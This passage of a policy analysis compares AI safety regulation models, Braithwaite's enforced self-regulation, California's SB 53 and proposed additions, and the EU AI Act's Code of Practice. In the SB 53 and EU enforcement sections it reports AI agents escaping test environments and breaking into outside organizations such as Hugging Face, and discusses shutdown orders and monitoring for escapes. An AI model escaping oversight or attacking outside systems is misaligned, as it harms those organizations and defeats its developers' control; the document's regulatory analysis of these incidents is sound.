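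The minimum standards can be overall targets instead of a detailed code. For coal mines, Braithwaite suggested that the legislature could order the agency to approve only rules likely to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. It could also base the standard on the records of the safer companies. Five of the twenty largest American coal producers had fewer than 6 injuries that caused lost workdays per 200,000 hours worked (about what 100 full-time employees work in a year), while one producer had 21. The agency could then reject any company's rules unless it expected them to bring the rate below 6.

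The rules also don't have to be equally strict for everyone. Braithwaite borrows an argument from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Suppose ten factories pollute a river equally. If a standard demands a 20% cut and all ten comply, pollution falls by 20%. If a stricter standard demands a 50% cut and seven factories find it cheaper to risk the fine, the other three reduce the total by only 15%. An agency that approves rules factory by factory could ask for 50% from the three that can afford it and 20% from the rest, which reduces the total by 29%.

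### Why "true and fair" is hard to prosecute

Braithwaite's main illustration is company accounting. Most countries require companies to publish accounts that are "true and fair" or that follow "accepted accounting standards", and can prosecute companies that do not. Suppose a prosecutor charges a company with using a misleading method to hide assets from the tax authorities. The company can easily find an eminent accountant to testify that the method is professionally acceptable, because accountants disagree about what "true and fair" means.

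A detailed code would solve that problem, but no single code suits both a small shop and a multinational, or both a bank and a manufacturer. Companies also need their accounts for making decisions, and accounts that mainly serve the public's purposes are less useful to managers. Legislatures around the world have therefore generally chosen vague, unenforceable standards over precise but inefficient ones.

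Under enforced self-regulation, each company would write its own accounting rules, which would have to suit its business and keep its accounts reasonably comparable with those of other companies. Once the agency had approved the rules and investors could read them, any departure from them would by definition be unacceptable accounting. Suppose a company's approved rule is to write off debts that customers have not paid within 180 days. If its accounts still list a debt unpaid for 300 days as an asset, the prosecutor can rely on the rule and the ledger, without having to prove what accountants in general accept.

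Two features of the model make this prosecution easy. The rule is specific because the company wrote it for its own circumstances, and the agency would have rejected a vaguer one. Making self-written rules legally binding without requiring agency approval provides only the first feature, and a company that writes its own binding rules has good reason to keep them vague.

An AI developer about to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen could promise that outside testers will spend at least 200 hours trying to get around the model's safeguards. If testing stops after 120 hours to meet a launch date, the developer has broken its framework, and its own records prove it. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, it could stop at the same point and find an expert to say that 120 hours was appropriate.

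The difference can be put as a formula. Leaving reputation aside, the penalty a company should expect for cutting a corner is

*d* × *v* × *F*,

where *d* is the chance that the state finds out, *v* is the chance that a court agrees the company broke its rule, and *F* is the fine. Suppose *d* is 30% and *F* is SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If the rule is precise and *v* is 90%, the expected penalty is $270,000. If the rule is vague and *v* is 10%, it is $30,000. The company has cut its expected penalty by almost nine-tenths through drafting alone. An agency that can return vague text takes *v* largely out of the company's hands.

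Companies sometimes write precise rules anyway, because their staff need clear instructions and their customers want assurance. Anthropic's early promise to evaluate its models every three months was one such rule.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous about when extra safeguards applied. An agency reviewing the framework beforehand could have asked which reading the company intended, and its approval would have fixed the answer before the model was released. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. Without the power to approve frameworks, though, the state could do little more than recommend more detail.

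### What changed in 1992

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) includes a revised and expanded version of the 1982 article. It keeps the model's two central requirements, that companies write their own rules and that a public body ratify them. The book changes the model's place among other kinds of regulation and puts more emphasis on the order in which enforcement happens.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators should have a range of strategies, from letting an industry regulate itself to issuing commands and punishing disobedience. Regulators should escalate when the industry performs badly and relax when it performs well. Enforced self-regulation became a middle option that government can adopt when ordinary self-regulation fails. It also has escalation built in, since the company enforces its rules first and the state steps in if that fails.

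The book also gives outsiders a larger part. In the 1982 model, citizens' groups commented on proposed rules. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that regulators who cooperate closely with an industry may end up serving it, which scholars call capture. They proposed "tripartism", which would give citizens' associations real power in the regulatory process alongside the agency and the industry. They presented tripartism as separate from enforced self-regulation, but noted that some ideas in the book solve problems that others leave open. The two ideas fit together well, because an agency that negotiates privately with each company over its rules is at obvious risk of capture.

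### SB 53, component by component

The table compares SB 53 with the eight steps of the 1982 model.

| Component of Braithwaite's model | In SB 53? | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Law compels each company to write rules | Yes | Large frontier developers must write and publish a framework |
| An agency approves the rules or returns them | No | None |
| Outsiders comment on proposed rules | No | The public can read the framework once the company publishes it |
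| The legislature sets minimum standards | Partly | Ten topics and a definition of catastrophic risk, but no required level of safety |
| An independent internal group polices the rules | Partly | The framework must describe internal governance for carrying it out |
| The state audits that group | No | None |
| Managers' overruling of the group must be reported, on pain of criminal liability | No | Protection for employees who choose to report violations |
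| Breach is punishable by law | Yes | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 fully contains the first and last components, and parts of two others.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but it has no power to approve or reject developers' frameworks. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes the requirements as largely public reporting. Outsiders can object to a framework after it is published, and the company may listen, but no official has to consider their objections before the framework takes effect. The arrangement differs in the EU, where developers that sign the Code of Practice must send their frameworks to the AI Office.

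The partial score for minimum standards is generous, because requiring companies only to address a topic sets a very weak minimum. The California Assembly analysis called the bill "light-touch". In the coal example, a law like SB 53 would require mining companies to explain how they prevent roof collapses but would not set a limit on the number of collapses. Part of the reason may be that AI has no long record of catastrophes from which to set a target. But records of lesser failures are accumulating. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A legislature could base a target on a count like that, much as Braithwaite proposed to do with injury rates, although a target based on self-reported incidents would also reward companies for failing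 to detect them.

SB 53 calls for internal governance, but the people responsible for it can report to the executive whose product they are judging. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles Braithwaite's compliance director in some ways, since a release needs the officer's approval. But if the company overrode Braithwaite's director, the director would have to tell the government or face prosecution. In California the officer is allowed to tell the government, and SB 53 protects her from retaliation if she reports a violation, but a release that overrides her advice may not violate anything. Voluntary reporting also depends on someone being willing to take the personal risk.

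The missing state audit matters in California's case against OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and answered Bonta's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Whoever is right, the state began investigating after the attack. Under Braithwaite's model, inspectors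 would already have been auditing OpenAI's internal monitoring group, including whether it could detect an escape.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 made such a failure punishable in itself when the policy is part of a company's framework, but the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

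The choice of laws may reflect what each one offers. The unfair competition law provides $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so one maximum penalty under SB 53 equals 400 such violations. But Bonta also wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own rules, whereas a nuisance claim lets the state argue that OpenAI's testing was dangerous whatever its rules were. In Bonta's second argument, the state is judging a company's conduct directly, as it ordinarily does, without relying on self-regulation.

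### Is punishment enough for the label?

One argument for calling SB 53 enforced self-regulation is that the term fits literally, because companies write the rules and the state enforces them. The greatest change from a purely voluntary framework is that breaking a promise is now illegal, and a label that leaves this out seems to miss the point of the act. Braithwaite also described existing practices in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals as partial versions of his model, so a law need not match it completely to count as a version of it.

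Supporters of the label can also argue that approval would add less than it seems. An agency needs a standard to judge rules against, and SB 53's minimum is mostly a list of topics. If the legislature only added an approval step, officials would have clear grounds to reject a framework that omitted one of the ten topics, but much weaker grounds to reject one that covered all ten badly.

Approval might also be too slow for AI. According to figures Braithwaite cites, in 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear power plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in 34 months, or a new one about every four months. If each had taken six months to approve, the company would often have been writing the next version before it could use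 the last.

Braithwaite answered the general worry about delay by arguing that rules for a single company would move faster than rules for an industry, because approving an unusual rule for one company would set no precedent for the others. When a new danger appeared, every company would have to write stricter rules at once. The agency might argue for months with the reluctant companies, but the willing ones would already be following their new rules. The AI industry has an advantage here because only about a dozen companies have frameworks to review. But the argument about precedent is weaker for AI, because frontier developers compete closely and a company whose rival had won approval for a looser threshold would ask for the same. Different rules for different companies are also less attractive when the danger is a catastrophe. In the river example, one factory's large cut makes up for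 another's small one, but if one developer's model helps someone start an epidemic, its rivals' extra caution does not compensate.

These arguments are about whether approval would be useful, not whether the concept requires it. Braithwaite's own writing suggests that it does. He attached legal punishment to "privately written and publicly ratified rules", and the short summary that Ayres and Braithwaite gave ten years later still includes ratification.

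Ratification also justifies the punishment. Braithwaite admitted that punishing companies under rules they had written themselves might sound radical, but argued that it was less extreme than it sounded because an agency would approve only rules consistent with minimum standards enacted by the legislature. Under SB 53, the state can go to court to enforce company rules that no public body has examined. A company with unusually strict rules can therefore owe a penalty for conduct that is legal for its competitors. Braithwaite's model also allows different rules for different companies, but a public agency has to approve them.

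Braithwaite's accounting example is the strongest reason not to call current law enforced self-regulation. He designed the model to avoid standards too vague to enforce, and a law that lets companies write their own vague standards recreates that problem. SB 53 also lets a company replace its framework without anyone's consent, so the company can change the rule that the state enforces against it whenever it wants.

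In the narrow sense, enforced self-regulation is Braithwaite's model, in which a public body must approve the rules a company writes for itself. In the loose sense, it is any arrangement in which the state backs self-written rules with penalties. SB 53 qualifies only in the loose sense. The problem with the loose sense is that it gives the same name to laws that let an agency reject a weak rule and laws that do not, although that difference determines who decides how safe a company has to be. "Mandated self-regulation with legal penalties for breach" is longer but describes SB 53 more accurately. "Partial enforced self-regulation" is also defensible if the writer says which parts are missing.

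New York's and Illinois's laws raise some of the scores but don't change the label. New York requires more detail, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, which partly makes up for the lack of a state audit. Neither law appears to give the state the power to send a framework back.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

California may soon add to SB 53. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich then advised the state's Government Operations Agency as outside experts, and the agency published its recommendations on November 18.

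The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes what the agency wants:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers.
- Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
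- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The agency also wants to require companies to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

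The recommended baseline standards would fill the largest gap in current law other than the lack of an approval step. A company could no longer satisfy the law with a framework that covered every topic but promised little. Even without an approval step, the attorney general could compare a framework or a company's conduct with the state's minimum and sue if it fell short. But the state would do this after the company had acted, whereas the agency in Braithwaite's model would review the company's rules before they took effect.

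Whether this still counts as self-regulation depends on how much the state's standards leave companies to decide. If a standard required developers to have outsiders test every powerful model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, companies would still choose the tests, the passing scores and the safeguards for models that failed. The standard would then be a minimum in Braithwaite's sense. If it also specified the test questions, the passing score and the safeguards, companies would have no rules left to write. That would be direct regulation, and it would bring back the problem of applying a single code to very different companies. The problem would be larger than under SB 53, because the standards would apply to all AI developers, not only the largest.

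Independent testing would supply some of the checking that SB 53 lacks. Braithwaite wanted company inspectors to check the company's work and government inspectors to check the company's inspectors, whereas California's proposal would have outsiders test the models themselves. Such tests could catch a dangerous model that a weak internal group had missed, but they would not necessarily reveal whether managers had been ignoring that group.

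The shutdown protocols come closest to the full model. The companies would develop them, and someone else would have to verify them before the state could rely on them. If the verifier were a public body that could reject a protocol, this part of the law would be close to enforced self-regulation in the narrow sense, though the rest of the framework would remain unratified. If the verifiers were private, the classification would depend on whether the state had to accept their judgment.

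Newsom's announcement does not mention any agency having the power to approve a company's framework or send it back. It also does not mention public comment on frameworks, a duty to report when managers overrule safety staff, or criminal liability for failing to report this.

The recommendations go beyond self-regulation in proposing a state shutdown order, which would not depend on a company's own rules. A developer could follow its framework fully and still have to switch off a model because officials judged it dangerous. Newsweek reports that the proposal, nicknamed a "kill switch", is for several layers of intervention rather than a single switch, but the state would still decide whether to intervene.

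The power to limit recursive self-improvement is also direct regulation. Eight days before the agency published its recommendations, Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-R&D threshold in its own policy. The policy called for further precautions but let the company continue training. Under a state cap, officials could instead decide how far AI systems may go in building their successors, and Anthropic's policy would matter only where it was stricter. The cap and the threshold differ somewhat in scope, because the threshold concerns a faster pace of progress, which could come about while humans still direct the research.

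California has partly followed the escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. The state first left frameworks to the companies, then required them, and after companies lost control of their models it proposed to take over some of the decisions. But it would largely skip the middle option, enforced self-regulation. An official could stop a model in an emergency but would have had no earlier power to tell its developer that the rules for testing it were too vague.

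That choice has reasonable grounds. Shutdown orders are for emergencies, when drafting, comment and approval would take too long. Baseline standards also mean the state does not have to negotiate with each developer separately, which lowers the risk of regulatory capture. But the state would have to know enough to write the standards itself, and California's SB 53 gave companies control over their frameworks largely because companies have much of the expertise.

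OpenAI's proposal of August 2026 is more modest. The Next Web reports that the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would raise the minimum standards by naming a danger that every developer must watch for, but each company would still choose its methods. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in mechanism for pausing. On that point OpenAI and California are closer than their lawsuit might suggest, although they may mean very different things by a pause.

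None of the November recommendations is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. A bill could still add an approval step for frameworks, and it could also make state standards so detailed that approving a company's own version would have little purpose.

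## Co-regulation: the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for developers of the most capable AI models. Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice on how to meet those duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may write binding rules itself if the code proves inadequate.

People often call the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice co-regulation. The term fits fairly well but describes only half of the arrangement, because the code also requires each company that signs it to write its own safety framework.

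### What "co-regulation" means

In December 2003 the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, concluded an Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making. According to *Better lawmaking Information Note 2*, it contained the three institutions' first shared definitions of co-regulation and self-regulation. In co-regulation, a legislative act sets objectives and entrusts "parties which are recognised in the field" with achieving them, such as businesses, employers and trade unions, campaign groups or associations. The *Penguin Companion to European Union* quotes the agreement's definition of self-regulation, in which such parties adopt guidelines "amongst themselves" and for themselves.

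For co-regulation, the agreement required the Commission to verify that what the parties agreed complied with EU law, and required the legislative act to provide for the possibility that the parties failed. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) records a committee's advice that Parliament should reject any co-regulatory law without explicit provisions on verification and a "call-back" mechanism, which lets the legislature take the matter back. The agreement also ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake, which might have excluded a code on catastrophic AI risk.

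In 2016 a new agreement replaced the 2003 one and left out the definitions. The idea still appears in the Commission's internal guidance on lawmaking and in laws for particular sectors. The 2018 revision of the EU's audiovisual media directive, for example, describes co-regulation as a regulatory role that stakeholders share with public authorities, and adds that the state should be able to intervene if a scheme misses its objectives.

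Scholars disagree about how much the term "co-regulation" covers. Linda Senden's *Soft Law, Self-Regulation and Co-Regulation in European Law* (2005) treats the EU's version as a top-down method in which the legislature acts first and private parties work within the legislation. Christopher Marsden's *Internet Co-Regulation* (2011) uses the word for many kinds of interaction between general legislation and self-regulatory bodies, and ranks them by state involvement on a scale modeled on the Beaufort wind scale. An industry code that government later recognizes could be co-regulation for Marsden, but it would be hard to fit into Senden's account because no legislation came first.

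To tell co-regulation from coerced and mandated self-regulation, it helps to ask what happens if nobody writes the detailed rules:

- Under coerced self-regulation, government may carry out its threat to legislate, but until it does, the industry has broken no law.
- Under mandated self-regulation, whoever had to write the rules has broken the law.
- Under co-regulation, the goals in the legislation still bind everyone, and a public authority can supply the detail itself.

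### The duties in the Act

The AI Act's special duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that the Commission can also designate models itself. The threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue condition, so a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would normally be subject to duties in Europe but not in California.

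A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
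- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties mentions a safety framework. The Act is more demanding in principle than SB 53 because Article 55 requires companies to reduce risk, whereas SB 53 requires a framework and lets each company decide how strict to make it. But Article 55 doesn't specify how companies should plan and record the work, which makes it as vague as the "true and fair" standard in accounting.

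### How the Code came about

The Act addresses that vagueness through a code of practice. Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate its drafting, and allowed the office to invite developers to take part. Civil society groups, academics and independent experts could support the process.

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They published three drafts before the final version, and developers commented on them alongside other stakeholders and met the experts in separate workshops. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports 13 experts and more than 1,000 stakeholders, while Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the number of stakeholders above 1,400. The Commission received the final version on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

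The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk, so that chapter applies to a small number of companies. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission concluded that the Code was adequate under Article 56, while the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, was to assess it separately. The Commission was judging whether the Code covers the duties in the Act, not judging any company's safety measures.

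Companies then decided whether to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

### What a signature is worth

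A developer may rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators must assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Code gives no such presumption, so the Commission remains free to conclude that a signatory has not done enough.

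In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirmed that the codes have "limited legal effect" (Recital 41). For that reason it removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now assesses a code, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Article 55 still refers to developers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone. The recital suggests a sensible reading, that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is sufficient.

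The removal matters for classification because formal approval would have looked much more like ratification of the Code. The Code now has only a published opinion that it covers the right duties.

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined mostly by what a system is used for. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, but for models that were already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

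### Companies that do not sign

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not list what qualifies. In guidelines from the same month, the Commission suggested that a non-signatory could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information.

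Meta could offer its own safety framework as evidence. The version it published in February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Code also covers loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people. If Meta relied on that version, it would have to show how it handled these two risks or argue that its models did not pose them.

By not signing the Code, Meta avoids committing to its deadlines and can argue that the Act requires less than the Code does. But it has to convince the Commission, which would naturally use the Code as its point of comparison.

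### What a signatory's framework must contain

In Commitment 1 of the *Safety and Security Chapter*, each signatory agrees to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework, implement it, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it. The chapter contains ten commitments, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, and the framework describes how the company will carry out the other nine.

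Much of the Code's content resembles the frameworks companies wrote for themselves. A signatory must define the points in a model's development at which it will run evaluations. It must also set risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards it will need on reaching each one. The Code adds requirements that many voluntary frameworks lacked. Tiers must be measurable, at least one must be above the level the model has reached, and the company must leave a safety margin for error in its tests. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached.

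The company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it has to justify the decision and act on it. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold back, restrict, or withdraw the model. A framework that covered every subject in the Code but promised only "appropriate" measures at some unspecified level of danger would fall short of the Code's requirements.

Commitment 8 covers responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it day to day ("owning" it), supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the allocation in its framework. Stelling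 and colleagues found that frameworks said little about this in 2025.

The Code lets each signatory work out the details of its own framework, so two signatories can comply while setting quite different tiers. It allows this because the most effective ways to make these models safe are still "an evolving challenge", as signatories recognize in the text that the European Commission (2025) published, and because the chapter is meant to encourage them to improve on current methods.

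Signatories must send several documents to the AI Office:

| What the company sends | When |
|---|---|
| The framework, unredacted | Within five business days of confirming it, which the company must do at least two weeks before release |
| Updates to the framework | Within five business days of confirming them, with a record of what changed and why |
| A Model Report on the risks of a particular model and the safeguards against them | By the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases |
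| A first report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The company must also assess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it, as the law firm BCLP notes.

Whether a company must report an incident depends on how the rules define a reportable one. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if no one is hurt. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to tell them about the attack on Hugging Face, but the company did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to the news site Euractiv.

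### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has no power to approve a framework or send it back before it takes effect, so it does not ratify frameworks in Braithwaite's sense. A company may release a model two weeks after confirming its framework, even if the Office has not read it. The Office's powers apply to the company's compliance with the Act, and it can use them at any time.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice, and the Office held them for a year before it could enforce anything. An official who thinks a framework's tiers are too loose can say so in these dialogues. If dialogue fails, the Office can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model's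 availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than under SB 53.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. It sent them to providers of general-purpose models and asked those whose models pose systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents developers describes supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

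Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, explained the aims to Euractiv. The Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Euractiv article, does not identify the recipients. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and after that the company risks a fine.

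In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents broke into outside organizations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, adds that, according to the AI Office, the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. This is a practical difference between the European arrangement and a voluntary framework, under which a company decides when it has explained enough.

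Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers reach. Google had just disclosed that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

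The text of the Act supports both sides. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its security tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and that phrase would have little effect if the duty covered only what happens after release. The Commission could also argue that a test stops being a laboratory test when the model attacks a real company, even if nobody intended the attack.

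The Commission seems to have the better argument for a model already on sale, since the developer clearly has duties for it, but the exclusion is much harder to get around for a model that the company never releases. Signatories of the Code are in a weaker position to object in either case, because they have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This promise may be part of what Meta meant when it said that the Code went beyond the Act.

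The other doubt is about the AI Office's capacity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has since added a requirement for "adequate resources" for the Office, without a number. A 60-member panel of independent scientists also supports the Office, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for company staff to report violations. So far, the Office's known formal steps are requests for information.

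### Co-regulation or official guidance?

The main objection to calling the Code co-regulation is that developers did not write it. Under the 2003 definition, the legislature entrusts its objectives to recognized parties such as businesses, unions and associations. For the Code, a public office picked 13 experts, who only consulted the companies and many others, so it is certainly not self-regulation by the AI industry. One could even call it official guidance that outsiders wrote for the Commission.

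Several facts support that description. The Commission judged whether the Code was adequate. The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up so that they would all apply the Code consistently. In its report on Commitment 8, the Commission interprets the Code much as a court would interpret a statute, by considering its purpose, the ordinary meaning of its words and the surrounding law. If the Code were an agreement among companies, it would be more natural to ask what the companies had meant.

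Unlike agency guidance, however, the Code needs signatures. Guidance gives an agency's reading of the law, which is the same for everyone the law covers, while the Code consists of promises made only by the companies that sign it. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, sign one chapter, as xAI did, or withdraw later. Developers also shaped the content more than the list of authors suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks with capability thresholds before the drafting began, and the experts who wrote the Code adopted that approach and made it stricter.

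Co-regulation in the wider sense requires only legislation that sets the goals, people outside government who work out the detail, and a public authority that can step in. The Code meets all three conditions. Article 55 sets the goals, and the experts who drafted the Code were not officials. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may issue common rules that apply to every developer, a power close to the call-back mechanism Parliament wanted in 2003. The wider sense is preferable because calling the Code guidance would hide that companies chose to be bound by it. Someone who uses the narrower sense could reasonably call it an "expert-drafted code with legal backing" instead.

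For Meta, though, the guidance label is fairly accurate. Meta never agreed to the Code, but the Commission is likely to measure Meta's alternatives against it. This may explain why CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code both as a voluntary tool and as "a minimum standard of practice". A company is free not to sign, but doing much less than the Code requires would be risky.

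### Two layers

The Code and a signatory's framework are different kinds of rules, and the classification questions get different answers for each.

| Question | The Code of Practice | A signatory's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does law require the rules? | The Act provides for codes, but no company has to sign one | The Code requires it; the Act does not mention it |
| Who writes them? | Independent experts, after consultation | The company |
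| Must a public body ratify them? | The Commission assesses whether the Code is adequate | No; the AI Office receives a copy |
| Is there a floor on content? | Yes, the duties in Article 55 | Yes, the Code's commitments |
| Who checks? | The Commission and the Board monitor whether the Code works | The company first, then the AI Office |
| Who punishes a breach? | The Commission, if the breach also infringes the Act | The same |
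| Did government pressure produce them? | Yes, through the Act | Partly; several companies had one before |
| One firm or a group? | All signatories | One firm |

The upper layer is co-regulation. The lower layer is single-firm self-regulation, subject to minimum requirements written by others. It resembles mandated self-regulation, except that the duty to have a framework comes from a code that the company chose to sign. A non-signatory could in theory satisfy Article 55 without a document called a framework, though it would be hard to prove that it manages catastrophic risks without writing down how. From the Commission's perspective, the whole structure is meta-regulation.

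The two layers also affect what happens after a breach. Suppose a signatory promises in its framework to run a new round of cyberattack tests each time a model's training compute doubles, then skips a round. It has broken its own rule and its commitment under the Code to implement the framework. It has not automatically broken EU law, whereas in California the skipped round would itself be a violation. The AI Office would ask for an explanation, and the company could answer that it had still met Article 55 because other tests had kept the risk under control. If the Office disagreed, it could fine the company for failing to assess the risk.

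A weak framework is easier to challenge in Europe than in California. If a company set its cyber tier so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, California could not object, but the AI Office could argue that the tier did not meet the Code and that the company had not assessed the risk as Article 55 requires. The office could do so only after the framework had taken effect, and it would have to persuade the EU's courts if the company appealed.

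A company can also escape the Code's minimum requirements for frameworks by withdrawing from the Code, as signatories may do. It would still face the duties in Article 55 and the fines. But it would no longer have promised the EU to keep a framework, and any framework it did keep would be evidence of how it complied with those duties, with whatever tiers and deadlines it could persuade the Commission to accept.

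## Verified and accredited self-regulation: when outsiders check the developer

The EU's AI Office can examine a developer's models itself, but California has no routine way to find out whether a company follows its framework. Private outsiders could check instead, which would make a framework "verified" self-regulation in Black's sense, whether it is voluntary or mandated. Of the eight classification questions, outside checking necessarily changes the answer only to the one about who checks, and the company can still write and revise its own rules.

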